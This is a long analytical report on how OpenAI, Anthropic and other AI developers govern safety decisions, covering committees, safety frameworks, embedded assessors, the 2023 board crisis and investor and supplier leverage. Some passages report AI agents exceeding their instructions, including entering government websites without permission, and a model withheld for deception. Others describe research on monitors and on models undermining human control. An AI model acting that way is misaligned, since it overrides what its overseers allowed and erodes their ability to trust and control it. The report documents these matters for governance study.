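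OpenAI's main answer to the critics is that the committee can draw on the whole company. When OpenAI reformed the committee in 2024, it promised the committee regular reports on current and future models and contact with the safety and security teams. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI". Using the company's experts makes sense, because they know the models best and a separate staff could not repeat all their tests, but this gives the committee no independent way to find out what those experts or their managers have missed.

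### Changes since the incident

Christiano's appointment was the clearest improvement to the committee itself. Kolter had been its only member with a background in AI research, so the committee now has a second person who can question the company's evidence in detail. But Christiano is also a part-time director. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". It is hard to give the committee much credit by that standard, because outsiders can verify little of what it does.

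OpenAI has also changed its rules for employees and promised clearer instructions on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This rule would make a decision like the one on 27 June harder to repeat, provided the system rated the alert as severe. OpenAI did not say in its August account when staff must inform the committee.

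On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a trial of "embedded assessments" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will evaluate OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from a secure workplace on its premises. The trial's rules cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors could supply much of the independent evidence that the committee has lacked, especially if they report to it directly rather than only through OpenAI's managers.

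The committee also depends on employees who are willing to report bad news. Later in 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed a letter to the SSC and two other advisory bodies. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside safety experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. The three acknowledged that other versions of the events were circulating, and their account alone cannot settle whether OpenAI treated them fairly. But if they are right about their colleagues' fear, the next team that notices something like the message board may be slower to report it, and the committee will be even less likely to hear about it in time.

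## Who decides on safety inside the companies

By the time OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), Anthropic's trustees and most directors see a new model, employees have chosen the tests, read the results and formed a view on whether to release it. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that describes which risks the company tests for, what safeguards those risks require and who decides. In both companies the chief executive has a large say in the decision. At OpenAI, management can also rewrite most of the policy.

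### From test result to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" when it creates a new kind of threat, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

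Staff begin with automated tests and write up the results for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deeper study that may involve outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards. The SAG then judges whether these reduce the risk enough, and recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding safeguards.

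The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, who can accept or reject it. The SSC oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Apart from any outside testers, everyone who handles the evidence before leadership decides works for the chief executive. The SAG must also try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is reasonable in a company that releases models often, but it is also a reminder to the group that delays are unwelcome.

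Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold very sensitive details. They can also report suspected violations of the framework, and the company promises to investigate these reports. But a disagreement about risk is not a violation, and the framework's rules on internal governance do not give researchers the right to take their case to the SSC if they think the SAG misjudged a model.

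### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, more formal authority than any single member of OpenAI's SAG has. The officer has to make sure the company follows its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version, technical teams reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the officer decided together whether to go ahead. Before acting, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Staff could report violations to the officer anonymously, and a complaint about the officer could go to the board.

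The first two people in the post were co-founders, Sam McCandlish and, from October 2024, Jared Kaplan. A founder can contradict Dario Amodei, the chief executive, more safely than an ordinary employee can, because the founders have equal votes in the company that holds their controlling share. But a founder's fortune is in Anthropic stock, so a founder in this post is not a neutral judge of an expensive delay.

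Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models and give its reasons for continuing to develop and release them. A company can defend a risky model by arguing that the model adds little to the danger competitors' models already create. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, explains that when Anthropic relies partly on this argument, both the board and the LTBT must approve. This requirement gives the trust something close to a veto in such cases, which its stock does not.

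OpenAI's framework contains a similar argument but lacks the same kind of check. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause does not require the nonprofit's approval, although the SSC could still use its power to demand safeguards.

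### What management can rewrite

The LTBT's approval right lasts only as long as the policy that grants it. Anthropic (2026) described the policy as voluntary when it published version 3.0 on 24 February. The first version, from September 2023, had committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 instead separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Under the 2024 rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes, and the board had to consult the trust before approving them but did not need its agreement.

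OpenAI's managers have had more discretion. In April 2025 they removed persuasion from the risks that the Preparedness Framework tracks, arguing that other policies could address it better. In May 2026 the company published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's AI safety law and a European Union code of practice. It is narrower than the Preparedness Framework in several respects, but not all.

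| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control |
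| Models | New frontier models, including some agents that only employees use | Mainly models that OpenAI releases |
| Most dangerous capabilities | OpenAI halts development until it has specified suitable safeguards | No equivalent rule |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will use them if it thinks a release needs deeper testing and they are available | OpenAI "may" consult them |
| Role of the SAG | Judges thresholds and safeguards | Advises on whether the risks are acceptable |

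Not For Private Gain called the newer framework "watered-down". That is fair for its provisions on halting development and outside testing, but the framework also counts much smaller disasters and brings back manipulation. OpenAI's managers had dropped that risk from a policy they controlled, and they probably had to address it again because the European code covers it.

OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Critics worry that the company faces legal penalties only for departing from the newer framework, which California can enforce. OpenAI could delete the Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development without changing the newer document. Management must present material changes to the newer framework to the SSC "for oversight" and publish its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need the committee's approval.

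The rule on halting development soon faced a test. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its upcoming Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities. The company had promised to review the framework yearly and had expected to update it before any model got that far, but it had not updated it in 16 months. OpenAI slowed training and promised new safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent, a substantial amount for a company short of chips.

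OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical and described the safeguards. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising them. OpenAI could reply that it had now specified safeguards, which was all the rule required. The rule was weak because the managers who had to obey it could also write the missing standard when they wanted to continue.

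### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". In the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (NPR, 2026), she explained that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour. She also cited deception. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission.

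These grounds fit the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for a model with High or Critical capabilities. Staff can argue that a model is safe because it follows instructions and shows very few signs of deception. GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on both, so the SAG would have had good reason to recommend against release.

But OpenAI has not published the SAG's recommendation, and reports of the decision do not mention the SSC or the OpenAI Foundation, so the nonprofit's role is unknown. Management may have dropped the release before the SSC had anything to decide. Or the committee may have asked for more evidence, as its chair, Zico Kolter, testified it often did, and managers may have realised they could not meet the October date. Only the second case would be evidence that the nonprofit changed the outcome. In the first, managers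 may have been influenced by the expectation that the committee would object, but they may instead have feared lawsuits or bad publicity.

Given the timing, OpenAI could have had several motives for not releasing the model. AI executives were due at the White House the next day, and the company was still dealing with the Hugging Face incident. The loss also turned out to be limited, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). Still, a company that always put revenue first would probably have released the model with a warning.

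On the day of the announcement, the company also proposed making some safety decisions much earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and reward. Managers would then have to consider the risks before they had a finished product to sell and a launch date to meet.

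### Safety teams and employees' doubts

The people who run the tests have less job security than one might expect from the frameworks. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more capable than humans, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team the following May, when both of its leaders left. Fan and Nguyen attribute the departures to OpenAI's attempt to run a nonprofit and a business together. In October 2024 the company also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for more powerful systems.

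In a third case, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026, but OpenAI denied it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biology and hacking separately. OpenAI says they all report to Jain. This arrangement may bring specialists closer to the engineers whose work they assess. It also leaves Jain to do most of the work of combining their findings, soon after the previous head of safety systems announced that he was leaving.

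By November 2026, doubts had spread well beyond the safety teams. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

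Axios relied on insiders' accounts, which cannot show how common these views are, but the companies did not dismiss the problem in their replies. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Six days earlier, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Internal use matters for governance because a company could refuse to release a dangerous model and still use it to write code or train its successor.

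### Outside assessors

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, thinks outside testing also has to start long before a release. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. Assessors would also need to examine the company's controls and how it responds to warnings. Apollo therefore wanted assessors to have the same access as employees.

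Sam Altman promised almost the same thing on 12 September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. The trial that OpenAI announced in November is more modest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can reveal this, whether it happens when employees use the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce, another of the four organisations taking part, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

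Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This could discourage employees from reporting that a manager ignored a warning.

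OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the trial and its choice of assessors but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. Both judgments seem right. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, so readers will be able to tell whether a finding of no problems reflects limited access. Even so, the assessors can only supply evidence and have no announced power to delay a release.

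In October 2026, METR, an outside organization, published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

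METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review therefore checked management's conclusion against unpublished evidence, which a part-time board would find difficult to do. It also gave Anthropic's directors a reason to expect trouble, since a risk that is low because models are weak will rise as the models improve.

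### Auditors under the White House accord

Outside checks are due to become more common under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

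This order is awkward because the auditors may be in place before anyone has settled what they should audit against. The companies will also hire them, which gives auditors who want their contracts renewed some reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but they work under professional rules and legal liability that AI auditors mostly lack. Much will depend on whether the auditors can publish their findings and whether they report to managers or to the board.

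The same deadlines apply to a nonprofit-controlled company, a company with a trust, and several ordinary corporations. An outside auditor could make more difference at Meta or SpaceX than at OpenAI, because Meta and SpaceX have no separate body with a legal duty to put a mission first.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google bought DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, in 2014, and DeepMind's founders then spent years seeking more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year without granting them more independence. The founders had no votes to force the change because they had already sold the company.

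Google DeepMind has a safety framework and internal councils that review dangerous capabilities. The councils' members answer to Google's management, which answers to the board of Alphabet, an ordinary company. No outside trust or foundation can demand more caution for the sake of the mission. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before it published a safety report.

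Meta's Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the stockholders' votes, so he can resist investors much as Anthropic's founders can, but Meta's charter contains no public benefit for its directors to balance against profit. The company still published a framework in February 2025 under which it would stop developing a model if it could not reduce the model's critical risks. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's criteria when it set its own for choosing which risks to track. A conventional company can evidently write a respectable policy, but it can also reorganise the staff behind such policies, as Meta did in 2023 when it broke up its Responsible AI team.

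Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, as a Nevada public benefit corporation in 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI had no independent trust or foundation to object, so Musk could drop the status without a public fight. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish, then supplied one the following month. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026.

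### AI Now's claim that money always wins

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, examined whether a company's legal form changes any of this. Her study for the AI Now Institute, which researches AI in the public interest, compared the business structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies did. Because the three have different legal forms and OpenAI changed its form twice, she could compare both between companies and over time.

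She concluded that the companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". Lévesque (2026) was more cautious in an advance summary in *Coming Soon*, writing that corporate structure alone does not force companies to honour their missions and cannot withstand financial pressure. She expected stock market listings to increase that pressure.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have described how this could happen, through a process they call "amoral drift". *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published in the Harvard Law Review, describes their theory that market pressure and lax legal limits slowly destroy a company's social mission. No director has to reject the mission openly. Each compromise seems small, and the company needs money again before anyone has reversed the last one.

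Several events in 2026 fit this account. OpenAI fell behind on updating its framework while its models improved, and it offered outside assessors much less than the employee-like access Altman had promised just over two months earlier. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its share filing, the company would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow the development of advanced AI unless the rest of the industry did too.

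The recorded delays fit it less well, at least if "any tensions" means all tensions. Kolter testified to two formal delays that the SSC had requested, and OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Other developers with quite different legal forms have also held models back.

| Model held back | Developer's form at the time | What else could explain the delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, full version, February to November 2019 | Nonprofit, then a capped-profit company under it | The model earned almost nothing |
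| Google's LaMDA chatbot, 2021–22 | Subsidiary of an ordinary corporation | Google had a reputation and a search business to protect |
| Anthropic's first Claude, 2022 | Public benefit corporation, before the trust existed | The company was young and had few commercial obligations |
| An Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, 2026 | Public benefit corporation with a trust | Misuse could have brought lawsuits and regulation |
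| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | OpenAI was under political scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident |

These cases show that profit does not always prevail over safety, but they are weak evidence that special legal forms protect it. Google, an ordinary company, kept LaMDA from the public for longer than OpenAI held back Astra. It opened its chatbot Bard to users in March 2023, after ChatGPT had become a threat. Competition seems to explain that change better than Google's legal form, which had stayed the same.

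Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that corporate form makes a difference. It says the 2025 restructuring gave OpenAI more latitude to pursue profit, which implies that the earlier structure restrained the company to some extent. This is plausible given the change in directors' duties, but OpenAI's conduct since then cannot confirm it, because the company's models also became far more dangerous that year and the Hugging Face incident gave management reasons for caution that it would have had under any structure.

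Comparing companies is also a hard way to tell whether legal form affects safety decisions. Founders who worry about AI are more likely to choose a restrictive legal form, but they might delay more models even without one. The leading developers differ in wealth, leadership and the abilities of their models too, and with only five companies to compare, almost any explanation could fit the evidence.

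The public record of delays is also incomplete. A company may postpone a model for safety reasons without saying so, or blame safety when the model performs badly. Meta postponed its Behemoth model in 2025, reportedly because it had not improved enough, so that delay would not count as restraint. Releases that a more careful board would have stopped are even harder to identify, because most of them cause no visible disaster.

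The SSC's records would be better evidence than more announcements. If they showed that managers wanted to release a model but gave way to the committee's refusal because of its legal power, OpenAI's structure would deserve credit for the delay. Kolter's testimony comes closest to such evidence, but he said that nobody had pushed back.

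## How employees, investors and suppliers limit a board's power

A board with all the votes it needs can still fail to get its way if staff leave or the company's backers stop funding it. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and took him back within five days. Investors later made some of their funding conditional on OpenAI changing its legal form. Anthropic's largest outside investors have no general vote, but the company relies on several of them for computing power and further financing.

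### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit then had full legal control of OpenAI's business. Three of its six directors worked for the company: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Thursday 16 November, the board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman.

The board announced its decision on Friday. It also removed Brockman as chair but wanted him to stay as president, and he resigned the same day. According to Brockman, the only manager who had known in advance was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board made interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning either, as he testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

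Fan and Nguyen recount that by Saturday, investors and employees were pressing the board so hard that it reportedly wanted Altman and Brockman back. But on Sunday the board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch.

On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research laboratory there. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive three days earlier, also signed.

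OpenAI announced an agreement in principle late on Tuesday, and Altman and Brockman returned on Wednesday 22 November. Neither regained his board seat at that point. Bret Taylor, whom the staff had proposed as a director, became chair of a new board. The other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal who stayed.

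### Why the threat worked

OpenAI's employees had no vote on who ran the company, but Microsoft's offer meant they could leave together. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had offered to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). That was more than twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Microsoft also had computers and a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work there.

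Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire the staff "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the mission, California Insider reported. She said it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible. If the board had held out, the nonprofit might have kept control of a nearly empty company while its former staff built the same technology for Microsoft, which had no charitable mission.

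Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He said he had wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. But he acknowledged messages in which he vetoed some proposed directors and approved others. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board and no right to choose its members, so the messages are strong evidence that its influence went beyond its formal rights.

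### Competing explanations

Some of the evidence suggests that the directors were doing their job. Before the vote, Sutskever wrote a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a Californian news site. In one example from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but relied on its leaders to keep the board informed.

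If this explanation is right, the nonprofit's legal control failed in the kind of situation it was meant for, because the directors, after removing a chief executive they did not trust, could not make anyone work for his successor.

Others blame the way the board handled the dismissal. Nadella called it "amateur city" and said the directors never gave him clear reasons. Altman testified that they said little beyond accusing him of not being forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026). The board had a written report full of accusations but did not give the staff enough evidence to judge them.

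On this view, legal control can work if directors first have evidence they can share, a successor who will stay and some assurance that the company's main supplier will keep supporting it. But warning Microsoft or the staff would have given Altman's allies time to organise. The directors may also have kept quiet to protect managers who had confided in them.

A third explanation is that employees were protecting their own money. OpenAI was arranging a tender offer, in which staff could sell some of their shares to outside investors. A former employee who signed the letter told Obsolete that people had "millions of dollars on the line" and that they kept asking how the crisis would affect the sale. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for the claim that staff had acted only for money.

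There was some support for a financial motive, contrary to what the lawyers said, but employees also had other reasons for signing. The same former employee said many colleagues distrusted Altman but signed because they thought the company would otherwise collapse. According to a court report carried by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Former employees have also acted against their financial interests. Todor Markov, one of twelve who supported Musk's case in a 2025 court filing, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity.

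To the extent that money drove the revolt, a company that pays its staff in shares gives them a reason to oppose a cautious board. The company might remove that reason by changing how it pays them, but not by changing who elects its directors.

Fear that OpenAI would collapse seems to explain the signatures best, because it accounts for those of people who admired Altman, people who distrusted him and people who wanted to sell shares. The fear also reinforced itself, since an employee who expected everyone else to leave had little reason to stay, even one who agreed with the board. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and then reversed himself. He testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his change of mind "a Hail Mary".

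The crisis is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board delayed a model, because the directors had dismissed a popular leader. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 without a comparable revolt, but management publicly defended that delay. Neither company's board is known to have blocked a major release over the chief executive's determined opposition.

Anthropic's trust could face a similar threat if it replaced directors whom the staff supported. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees who join a competitor lose their special voting stock. But that stock has no claim on profits, so losing it would reduce their influence but not their wealth.

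### What Microsoft received for its money

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. In return, it received an exclusive licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could sell it too. Microsoft also gained the right to take part in "major decisions" affecting how it commercialised the technology, and to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI. Under the agreement, that number may eventually rise to one for every ten OpenAI employees.

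These rights gave Microsoft information and a voice, and the licence would have remained valuable even if OpenAI had collapsed. During the crisis, Nadella said in an interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Musk's lawyer presented this as evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Nadella answered that he had been talking about Microsoft's place in the technology and had wanted to reassure people that it would not all disappear.

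A company can have great influence over a partner without controlling it if the partner cannot easily replace the company's money and computers. OpenAI's lawyers have insisted that Microsoft never controlled OpenAI, because it held only a non-voting observer's seat on the nonprofit's board, for less than a year, and gave it up in July 2024. Their description of Microsoft's formal position is accurate, but it doesn't rule out this kind of influence.

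OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring extended Microsoft's rights to technology developed after OpenAI reaches AGI. OpenAI also committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, according to GeekWire. The companies changed their deal again in April 2026, and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft are now reportedly capped at $38 billion.

### The profit cap and what replaced it

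When OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, it limited how much investors and employees could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and any of their share of the profits above that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million, for example, could receive up to $1 billion.

OpenAI also warned investors that it might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research. The warning gave the board more freedom than the cap did, because a cap of 100 times only matters after an extraordinary success, and an investor whose stake has grown twentyfold still gains from the next release. In early 2023, Microsoft's planning documents set a target of $92 billion from about $13 billion of investment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is about seven times its investment,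 large enough to make a delay unwelcome.

The cap mainly determined who would benefit if AI became enormously profitable. In 2025 OpenAI replaced it with ordinary shares, whose returns have no upper limit. The investor in the example would now keep the whole $1.5 billion. The nonprofit exchanged its claim to everything above the caps for a 26 per cent stake and a warrant for more shares.

Suppose the caps had totaled $500 billion. Ignoring the warrant, later share issues and the nonprofit's own capped stake, the two arrangements would compare as follows.

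| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with a 26 per cent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $520 billion |

The new arrangement gives the nonprofit more money than the old one until total profits reach about $676 billion, and less after that. The nonprofit therefore gave up money in the case its founders had worried about, which was extreme success.

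David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, thought the nonprofit had given up significant value in both the 2023 Microsoft deal and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it received. Microsoft's lawyer asked him whether OpenAI, with a stake worth about $200 billion, lacked the money to pursue any part of its mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer replied that a board doing its duty could have obtained more. The jury did not weigh the argument because it decided Musk had sued too late.

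### Money that depended on restructuring

OpenAI's investors could push for the new structure without a majority on its board. In October 2024 they provided $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let them ask for the money back if OpenAI had not become a conventional for-profit company within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to provide $30 billion, but it could cut this by $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

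The nonprofit's board could still have refused to restructure, but under the terms OpenAI had accepted, refusing could have cost it up to $16.6 billion. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline.

Obsolete said that OpenAI's claim that investors were reluctant contradicted a Bloomberg report that they had wanted more shares than OpenAI was selling in its October 2024 round. Both statements could be true if some investors refused and others wanted more shares than they were allotted. In that case, the old structure lost OpenAI some potential investment but did not prevent it from raising the amount it sought.

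Investors also did not get everything OpenAI had first proposed, because pressure from the attorneys general led it to keep its nonprofit in control. SoftBank did not withdraw, and its finance chief said that "nothing has really changed" for SoftBank. Investors apparently cared more about getting ordinary shares with no profit cap than about who appointed the directors, or they did not expect the nonprofit to use its power often.

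### Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders

Anthropic orders computing capacity years before it knows how much it will need. By November 2026 it had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. The company expects the cumulative amount due to reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest to fall due between 2031 and 2045.

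Some of these bills do not depend on how much capacity Anthropic uses. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) lists minimum payments of about $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Looser arrangements, worth $213.8 billion according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), either depend on conditions, such as a supplier's financing, or allow termination.

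Google, Amazon and Microsoft also own Anthropic shares, sell its models to their cloud customers and develop competing models, so faster Anthropic releases serve only some of their interests. If Anthropic delays a version of Claude, Google may lose money on its shares but gain customers for its own model, Gemini, and it still collects the minimum payments. Those payments put pressure on Anthropic, which owes them whether or not it has a new product to sell.

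Some of the suppliers' financing depends more directly on growth. In March 2026 Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met conditions that included revenue targets. Google's share purchase at the November listing reduced the remaining amount to $10 billion. If Anthropic held back a model and missed a target, Google could defer some of this money just as Anthropic's sales fell. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reached computing-capacity milestones, so its financing depends on expansion rather than on any one release.

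The chip company Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and will lend it up to $42 billion to pay the rent. Interest is 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent on loans issued while Anthropic is in breach, and Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter. After a year, a $10 billion loan would grow to about $10.9 billion at the lower rate and $11.4 billion at the higher one. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its share filing that the arrangement creates potential conflicts of interest.

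SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business and a direct competitor, poses the most abrupt risk to Anthropic. Anthropic expected to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the agreed capacity was available. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. If SpaceXAI cancelled, it would lose a very large customer, but Anthropic could lose capacity before it had found a replacement.

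### Influence that others have used

Suppliers could use these contracts to pressure Anthropic but, as Zinner cautions, the contracts are not evidence that any supplier has done so. The evidence from OpenAI is much stronger.

| Who | Source of influence | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's employees | They could leave together. | They threatened to in 2023, and the board gave way. |
| Microsoft, at OpenAI | It could hire the staff and continue the work. | It offered them jobs, and Nadella vetoed some proposed directors. |
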